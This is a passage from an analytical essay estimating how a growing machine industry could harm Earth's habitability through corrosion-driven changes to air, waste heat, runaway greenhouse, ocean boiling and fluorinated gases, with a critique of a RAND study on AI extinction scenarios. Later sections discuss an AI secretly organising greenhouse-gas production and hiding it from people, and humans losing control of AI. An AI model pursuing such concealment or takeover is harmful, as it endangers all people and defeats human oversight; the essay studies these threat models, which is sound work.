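Computers provide the best evidence that some machines do better in dry or oxygen-free air. In June 2018 Microsoft lowered a sealed steel tube about the size of a shipping container to the seabed off Orkney in Scotland. According to Microsoft's *Project Natick*, the tube was filled with dry nitrogen at normal atmospheric pressure and held 864 ordinary servers, which drew 240 kilowatts. Seawater carried off their heat, and nobody touched them until the team raised the tube in July 2020. Spencer Fowers, a researcher on the project, explained the reasoning in Hellard's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*: "Things like oxygen, moisture in the air, that is really bad for computers."

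Microsoft reports that its underwater servers failed at one-eighth the rate of those on land. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* gives 6 failures among 855 servers under water (0.7 per cent) and 8 among 135 on land (5.9 per cent), which agrees with that figure. Hellard gives 8 failures among 864 under water, which would still be a low rate. Luck alone would produce a gap as large as the one in DCD's counts less than once in 5,000 trials. But with only 14 failures, the true ratio of the land rate to the underwater rate could be anywhere from about 3 to about 24.

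The nitrogen may not explain the result. Microsoft's team hypothesized that the main reasons were the nitrogen and the absence of people to jostle components, but had not yet tested this. The tube was also drier and colder than a normal data centre, and its temperature was steadier. Ben Cutler, the project's leader, put the temperature of the air entering the servers at 12 °C in Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018).

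A good control group would have separated these causes. Cutler said in the same interview that the team had built a copy of the capsule on land, partly as a control. DCD later reported that the 135 land servers were in a couple of racks in a normal data centre, alongside Microsoft's commercial machines. If DCD is right, the two groups differed in gas, humidity, temperature and human contact. Copper and silver corrode very slowly in clean, dry air at 12 °C, which suggests that dryness mattered more than the lack of oxygen and that dry air might have worked almost as well as dry nitrogen.

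A much larger dataset also points to humidity. *Environmental Conditions and Disk Reliability in Free-Cooled Datacenters* (Manousakis, Sankar and colleagues, 2016) tracked more than a million disks in nine Microsoft data centres for up to four years. Disks accounted for 89 per cent of hardware failures on average. Each year, 1.5 per cent of disks failed in a cool, dry building with chillers, compared with 3.1 to 5.4 per cent in four hot, humid buildings cooled with outside air.

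The researchers could not vary the humidity, so other differences between the buildings may have contributed, but the details fit corrosion well. Two-thirds of disk failures in one humid building involved the controller or its connections, which are exposed to the room's air, compared with one-third in a dry building. Failures in the humid building rose to four or five times the usual daily rate during the disks' second humid summer, not their first, as one would expect if the damage built up slowly. Technicians found corrosion on the failed disks.

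The cheaper cooling was still worth the corrosion for this operator, which could measure what humidity did to its machines. Over 20 years, cooling the building with the highest failure rate would cost about 74 per cent less than cooling one with chillers, even after including the cost of the extra disks. Most of the saving comes from doing without chillers, so the figure doesn't isolate the cost of keeping the air dry. Manousakis and colleagues also assume that a disk costs $100, while an AI server can cost several thousand times that, and its owner would pay more to protect it.

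An owner who wants oxygen-free air can get it cheaply. Data Center Knowledge quotes Cutler as calling nitrogen filling "pretty inexpensive". The tube has a volume of about 75 cubic metres, so it holds at most 90 kilograms of nitrogen, probably worth less than $100. If the nitrogen was responsible for the whole difference, it saved about five servers in every hundred over two years, and removing the oxygen from the air outside the tube would not have saved any more.

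### Taking the oxygen out of the atmosphere

Rusting removes almost none of the 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of oxygen in the air. A kilogram of iron takes up 0.43 kilograms of oxygen as it rusts. If all the steel now in use, very roughly 30 billion tonnes, rusted away, it would take up about 0.001 per cent of that oxygen.

Even that overstates the oxygen loss. Iron ore is mostly iron oxide, chemically close to rust, so smelting it removes as much oxygen from the iron as rusting later puts back. An electric smelter can release this oxygen into the air, leaving no net loss over the whole cycle. In a coke furnace, the oxygen leaves as carbon dioxide, and the net loss equals the oxygen needed to burn the coke.

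Burning fossil fuel has a larger but still limited effect. All fossil fuels together contain around 10,000 billion tonnes of carbon, by high estimates. Burning each tonne of carbon uses 2.7 tonnes of oxygen, and burning the hydrogen in oil, gas and coal uses some additional oxygen, so burning it all would use about 3 per cent of the oxygen in the air. The air would go from 20.9 to about 20.3 per cent oxygen. People would not notice the difference when breathing, and steel would rust as before.

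Killing every plant would do even less to remove oxygen from the air. Plants and algae release about 300 billion tonnes of oxygen a year beyond what they use themselves, but animals, fungi and microbes consume nearly all of it. If photosynthesis stopped, they would consume oxygen only until the organic matter ran out. Living things, soils and the sea contain roughly 4,000 billion tonnes of organic carbon, and its complete decay would use up about 1 per cent of the oxygen in the air. Newly exposed rock and volcanic gases would remove the rest over a few million years, so the air would stay breathable for longer than our species has existed.

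Machines that wanted the oxygen gone would therefore have to remove it deliberately, by finding something for it to react with. Ordinary rock contains ferrous iron, which can take up more oxygen:

4FeO + O₂ → 2Fe₂O₃

Removing a kilogram of oxygen takes 7 kilograms of ferrous iron. If the rock is about 4 per cent ferrous iron, removing all the oxygen in the atmosphere would take 2 × 10²⁰ kilograms of rock, equivalent to a layer half a kilometre deep over all the land on Earth. Human industry now extracts about 10¹⁴ kilograms of material a year, so extracting that much would take two million years at the present rate. The rock would also have to be ground to a fine powder, since oxygen hardly penetrates solid stone. Grinding typically takes about 20 kilowatt-hours per tonne, so grinding all of it would take as much energy as the world now uses in about 24,000 years.

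Using shale would require digging up perhaps a quarter as much rock, because shale often contains around 1 per cent organic carbon. This would produce about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of carbon dioxide, a third of the present weight of the atmosphere. Liquefying and storing the oxygen instead would take as much energy as humanity now uses in several thousand years. The tanks would have to hold a million cubic kilometres and stay below −180 °C for as long as the machines needed protection from rust.

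### Drying the air

Drying the air would do more to stop rust than removing the oxygen, but machines would have to keep removing water as fast as it evaporated. The atmosphere holds only about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ kilograms of water, a hundredth of the weight of its oxygen. Evaporation, mostly from the oceans, adds about 5 × 10¹⁷ kilograms a year, enough to replace all the water in the air every nine or ten days.

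Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.5 million joules, so evaporation uses energy at a rate of

(5 × 10¹⁷ kg × 2.5 × 10⁶ J/kg) ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ s) ≈ 4 × 10¹⁶ watts

That is about 2,000 times the 2 × 10¹³ watts that people use in total. A drying machine needs less, because water gives back its heat when it condenses. The minimum work needed to extract a kilogram of water from air at 40 per cent humidity is (*RT*/*M*) ln(1/0.4), where *R* is the gas constant, *T* the absolute temperature and *M* the molar mass of water. At 15 °C this is about 0.12 million joules, one-twentieth of the heat of evaporation. Perfect machines would therefore need about 100 times present human power use. Good dehumidifiers use roughly ten times the minimum work, so they would need about 1,000 times present human power use. Both figures assume that the sea keeps evaporating at today's rate, but it would evaporate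 faster into drier air.

Freezing the planet might be easier than drying the air or removing its oxygen. Rust nearly stops below 0 °C, and in climate models the oceans freeze over completely if sunlight falls by about 6 to 9 per cent. Machines might achieve that with reflecting particles in the upper atmosphere. A solar-powered industry would lose a similar share of its energy, which is a bigger loss than corrosion causes now. A nuclear-powered industry would avoid that loss, so freezing may be its easiest way to stop rust everywhere at once. Freezing would kill most life on the surface. It would also bury equipment in ice, weaken batteries and make ordinary steel brittle, so even a nuclear-powered industry might well end up worse off.

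Machines don't always benefit from dry air. Manousakis and colleagues give ASHRAE's allowable humidity range for servers as 20 to 80 per cent. The lower limit exists mainly because static electricity builds up in dry air and can destroy a chip. Some moving parts also need moisture. During the Second World War, carbon brushes in aircraft generators wore away within hours at high altitude, because graphite is slippery only when water vapour coats it.

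### What industry uses oxygen and water for

Much of today's industry would stop without oxygen. Engines, gas turbines and cement kilns burn fuel in air. Blast furnaces burn coke, and most steelworks then blow pure oxygen through the molten iron to burn off its excess carbon, using about 80 kilograms per tonne of steel. Copper smelters use oxygen to burn the sulphur out of ore. Chip factories heat silicon in oxygen or steam to grow thin insulating layers of oxide.

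A machine industry could replace fuel with electricity and make oxygen for the remaining uses by splitting water. Splitting water takes about 6 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of oxygen, compared with around 0.3 to separate oxygen from air, though it also yields hydrogen. The need for oxygen is therefore a reason for machines to keep it in the air, but not an overwhelming one.

Heavy industry might even add oxygen to the air. Rock is nearly half oxygen by weight, and electrolysis can free it when making iron, aluminium or silicon. Industry makes nearly 2 billion tonnes of steel a year. If it made all of that by electrolysis, it would release a little under a billion tonnes of oxygen, too little to matter. A thousand times as much production would add about 0.07 per cent a year to the oxygen in the air, minus whatever was lost to rusting. After several centuries, vegetation would burn much more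 readily. This would harm life, but through the opposite change to the one in Yen's summary.

Industry also needs a great deal of water. Microsoft says land-based data centres consume up to 4.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, most of it for cooling by evaporation. At that rate, a data centre drawing a gigawatt would use about 115 million litres a day. Mines, paper mills, concrete plants and hydroelectric dams need water as well. Drying the atmosphere would cut off the rain that supplies all of them.

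The machines could use desalinated seawater. Desalination takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so it would add less than 2 per cent to the data centre's energy use, plus the energy needed to pump the water inland. The Orkney servers used no fresh water. Dry air would also make evaporative cooling work better. Manousakis and colleagues describe operators cooling hot, dry air by adding water vapour to it, which does little when the air is already humid. So some machines would benefit from drier air, and a shortage of rain would not stop them. They would still have to pay for desalination to save part of a corrosion bill of 3.4 per cent.

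### If industry keeps doubling

Protecting equipment with paint, zinc and sealed rooms costs more as the amount of equipment grows, while the cost of treating the atmosphere stays the same because all the equipment shares it. For a large enough industry, changing the air could therefore be cheaper.

A rough estimate of that size assumes that every cost is proportional to the energy it takes and that perfect air would save the full 3.4 per cent. Drying the atmosphere at 100 times present human power use would break even when industry was about 2,900 times its present size, because 3.4 per cent of its power would then equal the power used for drying. Industry would reach that size after between 11 and 12 doublings. With existing kinds of dehumidifier, it would take about 15. Removing the oxygen with powdered rock is a single job, so its break-even point depends on how long the machines are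 willing to wait. After about 13 doublings, the energy saved within a century would equal the energy used to remove the oxygen.

Twelve doublings take about 280 years at 3 per cent growth a year, but only 12 years for an industry of machines that doubles every year. The resources needed to change the atmosphere are a strong reason to expect machines to leave it alone while industry is near its present scale, but they do not protect it permanently.

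If many companies competed, industry would have to grow larger before any of them found it worthwhile to dry the air. Clean, dry air protects everyone's equipment, whoever pays for it. In Critch's network of automated companies, each of a hundred equal firms would receive only a hundredth of the benefit, and none would find it worth drying the air alone until industry had doubled nearly seven more times. Drying the air would become worthwhile sooner if the firms agreed to share the cost, or if a single system controlled the whole industry and counted the full benefit. For this kind of damage, life would therefore be safer among many competing companies than under one indifferent planner.

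Even the single planner would have heated the planet first. After 12 doublings, industry would use about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, two-thirds as much power as Earth absorbs from the sun, and nearly all of it would turn into heat.

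## How industry would heat the planet

Nearly all the energy that industry uses turns into waste heat. Machines can move this heat but cannot filter it out, and it leaves Earth only as infrared radiation to space. An industry that had doubled 12 times would release about 160 watts for every square metre of Earth's surface, including the oceans. By the simplest calculation, that would warm the surface by about 40 °C.

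### The energy balance

The calculation comes from two astrobiologists, Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, who set the energy arriving at the ground equal to the energy leaving it:

*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + ½*εσT*⁴ + *Q* = *σT*⁴

*S* is the sunlight that reaches the top of the atmosphere, 1,360 watts per square metre (W/m²). It is divided by four because Earth intercepts sunlight as a disc, while its surface has four times the area of that disc. *A* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that Earth reflects, about 0.3. The atmosphere absorbs a fraction *ε* of the infrared radiation from the ground and sends half of it back down. *T* is the surface temperature in kelvins, *σ* is the Stefan-Boltzmann constant, and *Q* is the waste heat from industry per square metre. Moving the atmosphere's contribution to the right-hand side gives

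*S*(1 − *A*)/4 + *Q* = *τσT*⁴, where *τ* = 1 − *ε*/2

If *T*₀ is the temperature without any waste heat, dividing this equation by the same equation with *Q* = 0 removes *τ* and *σ*. Sunlight contributes 1,360 × 0.7/4 = 238 W/m², so the warming is

Δ*T* = *T*₀ [(1 + *Q*/238)^¼ − 1]

People use about 180,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, or 20 trillion watts. Spread over Earth's 510 trillion square metres, that is 0.04 W/m². With *T*₀ at 288 kelvins (15 °C), the formula gives a warming of about 0.012 °C. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air have a radiative forcing of 2.7 W/m², nearly 70 times as much, so waste heat hardly matters to the climate today and would matter only if industry grew a great deal.

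| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (W/m²) | Warming without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 °C |
| 6,000 times, equal to absorbed sunlight | 238 | 54 °C |

Balbi and Lingam conclude that if energy use grows by about 1 per cent a year, Earth will become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years. Their lower threshold is 6 °C of warming. The ecologists Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw found that this might be enough to make global biodiversity collapse, because species die out when others they depend on disappear. The upper threshold is 42 °C of warming, at which the upper atmosphere becomes wet enough for Earth to start losing its water to space. Growth of 1 per cent a year from the energy use of 1800 would cause 6 °C of warming after about 970 years. From today's level, it would take about 630 years, and another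 210 to reach 42 °C. Energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1800, and growth at that rate would halve these times.

The formula is crude, and Balbi and Lingam check it against climate simulations by Mark Flanner. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, with waste heat of 1.2 W/m², the formula gives a warming of 0.36 °C, while the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C. This is a weak test, because wind carries heat out of a region and the formula describes a whole planet. But even if the formula were wrong by a factor of two, the timescale would shift by only 70 years if waste heat grew by 1 per cent a year.

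In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) calculate that waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year, the recent rate for data centres. They call this point the Kelvin limit. They apply the growth rate to all the energy the world uses, but by their own figures AI accounts for only about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity. Growth from that base would take about 40 years longer to reach the limit. They also seem to start from −18 °C, the temperature Earth would have with no greenhouse effect. Starting from the real average of 15 °C shortens 67 years to 62. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, points out that 67 years is an upper bound, since people would be unable to live on Earth long before its surface reached 100 °C.

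### Water vapour and the runaway greenhouse

Warmer air holds more water vapour, about 7 per cent more for each degree, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas. Melting ice also uncovers darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. The warming figures in the table are too low because they leave out these feedbacks. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 W/m², which would warm the planet by about 1.2 °C without feedbacks. Climate scientists' best estimate with feedbacks is about 3 °C, or roughly 0.8 °C per W/m². An industry a hundred times the present size would therefore warm the planet about as much as doubling carbon dioxide would, even if it emitted no carbon dioxide.

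Multiplying by 0.8 works for a few degrees, but a much hotter planet can lose the ability to cool itself. *The Runaway Greenhouse* (Goldblatt and Watson, 2012) explains how this differs from ordinary water-vapour feedback. A warmer surface normally sends more infrared radiation to space, so the planet settles at a new temperature. But water vapour absorbs infrared, so in very humid air only the radiation from the upper layers escapes. When the atmosphere is mostly steam, heating the sea adds more steam at the bottom without changing the temperature of those upper layers, and the radiation escaping to space stays the same as the surface warms. If the planet takes in more energy than this, it keeps warming until the oceans have evaporated and the surface reaches about 1,400 kelvins, or 1,130 °C. At that temperature the ground radiates at shorter wavelengths, which steam lets through.

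Earth now emits 239 W/m². Goldblatt and Watson give calculated values of 290 and 310 W/m² for the limit, and *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) gives a published range of 280 to 310. Waste heat would make up the difference when industry reached about 1,000 to 1,800 times its present size.

A three-dimensional climate model suggests that less waste heat might be enough. In *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (2013), the runaway begins when incoming sunlight averages about 375 W/m² over the globe, compared with 340 today. Earth would reflect about 30 per cent of the extra sunlight, so about 25 W/m² of waste heat, which an industry about 600 times the present size would produce, should have the same effect. The other estimates are higher because they assume that Earth would keep absorbing the same amount of sunlight, whereas a hotter and wetter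 Earth absorbs more.

Those figures range from nine to eleven doublings, and they might be too low. Nitrogen makes the temperature fall faster with height and could let the planet briefly emit more than the limit. According to *How does the background atmosphere affect the onset of the runaway greenhouse?* (2021), researchers disagree on whether this would delay the runaway. Still, if industrial heat equaled absorbed sunlight, Earth would have to emit 476 W/m², far above every estimate of the limit. The planet therefore could not settle at the 54 °C in the table.

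Waste heat can cause a runaway, but greenhouse gases probably cannot. Goldblatt and Watson think they are unlikely to be able to even in principle, although the climate scientist James Hansen wrote in 2009 that burning all the coal, oil and gas, along with tar sands and tar shale, would make a runaway a "dead certainty". Carbon dioxide makes it harder for heat to escape, but the planet still has to shed only the 239 W/m² it absorbs from the sun, which is below the limit. Waste heat raises the amount that has to escape, as a brighter sun would. Goldblatt and Watson expect the brightening sun to cause a runaway in about 2 billion years. They cannot rule out that greenhouse gases might push Earth into a much hotter state short of a full runaway, because scientists understand hot, steamy atmospheres poorly.

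No known machine could work at 1,130 °C for long, so an indifferent system that meant to stay on Earth would have its own reason to avoid a runaway. But if it limited warming only for that reason, it would act too late for most life. With feedbacks, 6 °C of warming takes about 7.5 W/m² of heating, which an industry nearly 200 times the present size would produce. The lowest estimate of the heating needed for a runaway is only about three times that, so industry would reach it in less than two more doublings. Servers would need more cooling as the air warmed, but they could keep running at temperatures that kill people and crops.

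### Solar, nuclear and fusion power

A nuclear reactor turns about a third of its heat into electricity. For each joule of electricity, it releases about two joules of heat at the plant, and the electricity becomes a third joule of heat wherever someone uses it. All three joules are added to the climate, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the uranium. A fusion plant that used its heat to drive turbines would add about as much heat per joule of electricity.

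A solar panel mostly uses sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway. It heats the planet only to the extent that it is darker than the surface it covers. Balbi and Lingam write the extra heat as

*Q*ₛ = *P* (*A* − *A*ₛ)/(1 − *A*ₛ)

where *P* is the power the panels take from sunlight and *A*ₛ is the albedo of the panels. For a perfectly black panel and an albedo of 0.3 for the rest of the planet, this comes to 0.3 joules of extra heat for each joule of power. They call it a lower bound because it assumes that the panel turns all the light it absorbs into useful power. Real panels turn about a fifth of it into electricity, so the extra heat is about 1.5 joules per joule of electricity, half as much as from a reactor.

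The heat that solar panels add also depends on the ground they cover. Pale desert sand reflects 35 to 40 per cent of sunlight, and covering it with panels would add roughly those 1.5 joules. Forests and open sea reflect about 10 per cent or less, as panels do, so covering them would add almost no heat. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already in the climate. This is nearly right for a panel on dark ground but wrong for one in the Sahara. It would also be wrong for solar power collected in space and beamed down, since all of that energy would be new to the climate.

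Solar panels on the ground would run out of land before they caused a runaway. If panels of today's efficiency covered all the land on Earth, they would supply about 270 times present energy use, less than half the lowest estimate of the energy use that would cause a runaway. The panels would kill most land plants by shading them long before the heat did.

Fossil fuels would run out even sooner. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the remaining coal, oil and gas hold about 640,000 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). The world now uses 633 exajoules a year. An industry a thousand times larger would burn all the remaining fuel in about a year, and one a hundred times larger would burn it in about ten. The carbon dioxide would then do far more harm than the waste heat. In climate models, releasing 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon, about half the carbon in fossil fuels by high estimates, warms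 the planet by 6 to 10 °C.

The uranium in known and expected deposits would power an industry a thousand times larger than today's for about three days in ordinary reactors. Breeder reactors, which use nearly all of the uranium instead of less than 1 per cent, could power it for several centuries with uranium from seawater. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in the sea, would yield 1.6 × 10¹³ exajoules through fusion, enough to run the same industry for 25 million years. A runaway caused by waste heat therefore requires fusion or a huge fleet of breeder reactors.

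Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will reduce waste heat by making the rest of the economy more efficient. They imagine each joule spent on computing saving ten joules elsewhere. Such savings cannot offset much growth. Even if AI eliminated all the waste heat that people produce today, it would save only 0.04 W/m², while an industry a hundred times larger would release 4 W/m².

### Whether machines could boil the oceans

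*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ends with a superintelligent AI pushing its technology to the limits of physics. According to The Listener, one way people might die in the book is that the AI uses the oceans as coolant and boils them dry. *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, a page on the book's website, lists boiling the oceans among the chapter's speculative technologies and calls the ending Yudkowsky and Soares's "actual best guess" about what is physically possible.

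The energy needed is easy to estimate. The oceans weigh about 1.36 × 10²¹ kilograms, and most of their water is at about 4 °C. Heating a kilogram to 100 °C takes 0.4 million joules and turning it into steam another 2.3 million, so boiling all of it takes

1.36 × 10²¹ kg × 2.7 × 10⁶ J/kg ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ J

Fusing about one four-thousandth of the deuterium in the sea would release enough heat to boil the oceans away, so fuel is no obstacle. If machines released heat at the rate Earth absorbs sunlight, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts, boiling the oceans away would take nearly 1,000 years, assuming all the heat stayed in the water. But a planet at the runaway greenhouse limit would radiate away 280 to 310 of the 476 W/m² it took in from sunlight and machines combined, so the process would take about 1,200 to 1,400 years. To finish in ten years, the machines would need about 600,000 times the power that people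 use now, or 19 doublings.

Some of the ocean would stay liquid until the water reached 374 °C, where the difference between liquid and steam disappears. Goldblatt and Watson explain that steam adds to the air pressure, which raises the boiling point as fast as the sea warms. Vaporizing the oceans this way would take about as much energy as boiling them away at 100 °C, because hotter water needs less energy to turn into steam.

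Everyone would die long before the oceans evaporated. If the heat stayed in the top 100 metres of the sea, that layer would warm by about 25 °C in the first year. Mixing with deeper water would slow the warming, but even if the heat spread through the whole ocean, the water would warm by about 0.7 °C a year. Within a few years, the wet-bulb temperature over much of the world would pass the human limit of about 31 °C, while well over 99 per cent of the water remained.

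The machines' reason for boiling the oceans is less clear. The oceans could absorb 3.7 × 10²⁷ joules, but only once. After that, all the heat would have to leave as radiation, and a steam atmosphere lets out only about 300 W/m² until the surface is hot enough to melt aluminium. A dry surface without an atmosphere could radiate nearly 900 W/m² at 80 °C, a temperature at which chips still work. Boiling the oceans would therefore leave a long-lived industry with worse cooling than before. It could make sense for machines that wanted one enormous burst of power before leaving or taking the planet apart. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that physics allows it, but a much smaller industry would be enough to kill people without boiling the oceans.

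### Freitas's heat limit

For more on boiling the oceans, the book's website refers readers to *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas. Freitas coined the word "ecophagy" for the consumption of an ecosystem by self-replicating machines, and he calculated how fast microscopic robots could turn the biosphere into copies of themselves. His paper gives little support to the idea of boiling oceans. The biosphere contains about 10²³ joules of chemical energy, 37,000 times too little to boil them, and Freitas calculates that this energy would warm the land and sea by only about 0.01 °C if it spread evenly as heat. He treats the boiling point of water as a possible limit on the robots, since they might need liquid water to digest living things.

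Ignoring heat, Freitas finds that robots that copied themselves every 100 seconds could multiply from a single one to the mass they needed in about two hours. Heat slows them down enormously. He takes the mass of living things as 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and assumes that rebuilding each kilogram gives off 100 million joules, for a total of 5 × 10²³ joules. The shortest time for the last round of copying is this energy divided by the extra power the planet can radiate at the highest temperature the robots will accept:

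*t* = *E* / (extra power radiated at temperature *T*)

Freitas estimates that a warming of 4 °C would take about 10¹⁶ watts of extra power, 500 times what people use. At that power, the robots would finish in about 20 months. If they let the planet reach 100 °C, they could finish in about 12 days. The time depends almost entirely on how much energy they waste. Robots that gave off only 100,000 joules per kilogram could finish in about 1,000 seconds at 100 °C, though Freitas knew of no design that efficient.

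Freitas leaves out the greenhouse effect, which he notes would make the warming worse. With present-day feedbacks, about 5 W/m² would eventually be enough to warm the planet by 4 °C. To stay within that limit, the robots would have to spread the same heat over about six years. But the sea would absorb part of the heat in the meantime and slow the warming, so his estimate of 20 months may be wrong by a factor of a few in either direction.

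McCluskey (2000), in *New paper on Grey Goo problem*, objected to Freitas's assumption that the robots would release all their heat in a way that forced them to work at higher temperatures. They might instead, for example, take apart living things first and leave the most energy-intensive work until later. The robots would then avoid some of the heat, but the organisms would still be destroyed. The heat limit protects life only if someone uses the extra months to stop the machines, which was Freitas's main point. Slow robots would give people time to respond, and fast ones would heat the planet enough for satellites to detect.

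Freitas (1999) had earlier estimated, in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, that all human technology could release at most about 10¹⁵ watts, 50 times today's use, without wrecking the climate. Nanorobots at a typical power density would reach that limit with a total mass of only 100 million tonnes, or about 10 kilograms for each of 10 billion people. The limit comes to 2 W/m², or about 1.5 °C of warming with feedbacks, which is reasonable for an industry run to protect the climate. An industry run without regard for the climate could release at least ten times as much heat before it risked a runaway greenhouse effect.

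Freitas also argues that giant sunshades could not raise the limit, because they would devastate photosynthesis. This seems wrong for 2 W/m² of heating, since cutting sunlight by about 1 per cent would offset it, and plants lose far more than that on a cloudy day. His objection is much stronger for an industry a thousand times the present size, because offsetting its heat would require the planet to absorb about a sixth less sunlight.

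### Fluorinated gases from chips and power lines

Some of the strongest greenhouse gases come from the industries that machines would most need. Chip factories etch silicon with plasma made from gases such as carbon tetrafluoride, and use nitrogen trifluoride to clean process chambers. Power companies fill high-voltage switches with sulphur hexafluoride because it stops sparks. Aluminium smelters give off carbon tetrafluoride and hexafluoroethane when the process goes out of balance.

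These gases are useful to industry because they are very stable, which is also why they stay in the air for so long. Rain, sunlight near the ground and the usual chemistry of the lower atmosphere cannot break their strong bonds to fluorine. Only ultraviolet light and charged particles high in the atmosphere destroy them, over centuries or millennia. They also absorb infrared at wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide let through. At low concentrations they do not harm lungs or circuit boards.

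| Gas | Approximate lifetime | Approximate emissions per year | Forcing from 300 million tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 1,000 to 3,000 years | 9,000 tonnes | 6.5 W/m² |
| Nitrogen trifluoride | 570 years | 3,500 tonnes | 4.8 W/m² |
| Hexafluoroethane | 10,000 years | 2,000 tonnes | 3.2 W/m² |
| Carbon tetrafluoride | 50,000 years | 15,000 tonnes | 1.9 W/m² |

Together, the four gases now add about 0.014 W/m², a third as much as waste heat. But waste heat stops when the machines stop, whereas the gases accumulate. A year's emissions at today's rate add roughly 0.0004 W/m². If industry were a hundred times larger and its emissions grew in proportion, the gases would add nearly 4 W/m² in a century, about as much as its waste heat. After another century at that size, they would be heating the planet about twice as much as the waste heat. If industry kept doubling quickly,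 waste heat would remain the larger source of warming, because the gases would not have time to build up.

### Whether a few hundred million tonnes would be enough

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Its researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to refute it using scenarios of nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes the heating scenario in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, an article in Scientific American. He thinks people would survive ordinary climate change, by moving to the poles if necessary, but that "a few hundred megatons" of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the weight of plastic made each year, would leave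 humanity nowhere to live.

Vermeer doesn't name the gases, but the description fits the ones in the table. They warm far more than carbon dioxide, factories can make them in bulk, and they last for hundreds or thousands of years. The forcing from a given mass follows from the number of molecules. For 300 million tonnes of sulphur hexafluoride, at 146 grams per mole, in an atmosphere of 1.78 × 10²⁰ moles,

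(3 × 10¹⁴ g ÷ 146 g/mol) ÷ (1.78 × 10²⁰ mol) ≈ 11.5 parts per billion

Each part per billion adds about 0.57 W/m², for a total of 6.5 W/m². At 0.8 °C per W/m², the planet would eventually warm by about 5 °C beyond the warming that has already happened. This estimate is probably too high, because each additional tonne adds less warming once the gas has absorbed most of the radiation at its wavelengths. A mixture of gases would partly avoid this effect, but most of the others cause less warming per tonne.

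A warming of 5 °C would be a catastrophe, close to the 6 °C that Balbi and Lingam use for the collapse of biodiversity, but it would not make the poles too hot for people. If that took 30 °C, for example, the same arithmetic gives about 1.7 billion tonnes. Vermeer's figure therefore looks several times too low, unless the warming set off one of the jumps to a hotter climate that Goldblatt and Watson cannot exclude. The threat would still be possible, since industry makes more than 1.7 billion tonnes of steel a year.

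Making the gas would be much harder than the comparison with plastic suggests. Sulphur hexafluoride is 78 per cent fluorine by weight, and most industrial fluorine comes from the mineral fluorspar. Mines produce about 10 million tonnes of fluorspar a year, roughly half of it fluorine, so 300 million tonnes of the gas would use nearly 50 years of output and more fluorine than all known fluorspar reserves contain. Phosphate rock contains much more fluorine in total, but only at a few per cent by weight, and extracting it would require building an industry to do so.

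### Whether it could happen by accident

Vermeer writes that none of RAND's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. For the heating scenario, The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* explains that an AI would need to organise large-scale chemical manufacturing and hide this from people, which it would do only if it aimed to cause extinction. RAND's researchers add that they don't know how AI would help to bring this about.

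This is convincing for an industry near today's size. At present rates, the four gases would take about 10,000 years to reach 300 million tonnes. Scientists would also notice a much smaller leak. In 2018 they reported about 13,000 tonnes a year of unexpected emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas that damages the ozone layer. Within a year, others traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Anyone releasing thousands of times as much would have to avoid detection by a network of monitoring stations that measures these gases in parts per trillion.

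RAND is right that an AI would need both a motive and secrecy to heat the planet this way while people control industry, but it would need neither once they had lost control. An industry a thousand times larger, with the same leaks per unit of output, would emit 300 million tonnes of the gas in ten years without anyone intending it. The machines in Critch's story would also have no reason to hide the gas, because monitoring protects people only if they can shut down the source, and in that story they no longer can.

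The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organisation that campaigns on dangers to humanity, made a related criticism. It argues that RAND studied how hard it would be to kill everyone, when the more important danger is losing control to an AI, which takes far less killing. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and led a country of 9 million to surrender. The organisation says that an AI with that kind of power over humanity can cause extinction by any means and over any length of time. It also objects that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to the three methods in the study.

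The reply is strong on time. RAND's obstacles, such as the need for secrecy and human help, all matter much less to a system that nobody can stop, and 50 years of fluorspar mining is no great obstacle to one that can wait. But the Rotterdam example shows only that an attacker can take control without killing many people. It doesn't show how likely an AI is to take control, or that it would then heat the planet. A hostile AI with that much power would also have quicker ways to kill people than a greenhouse gas. The gas is a more plausible danger in an indifferent industry, where it would escape because no one had a reason to catch it. The same industry could prevent most of the damage with the burners and plasma units that many chip factories already use to destroy the gas in their exhaust, but no similar equipment exists for waste heat.

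## Mining waste, smelter fumes and lasting chemicals

Unlike waste heat, mining and smelting have already killed forests and poisoned rivers. An industry of machines would need the same metals. Copper is a useful example to follow from rock to product because nearly every motor, cable and circuit board contains it, and its ore contains very little of the metal.

### One tonne of copper

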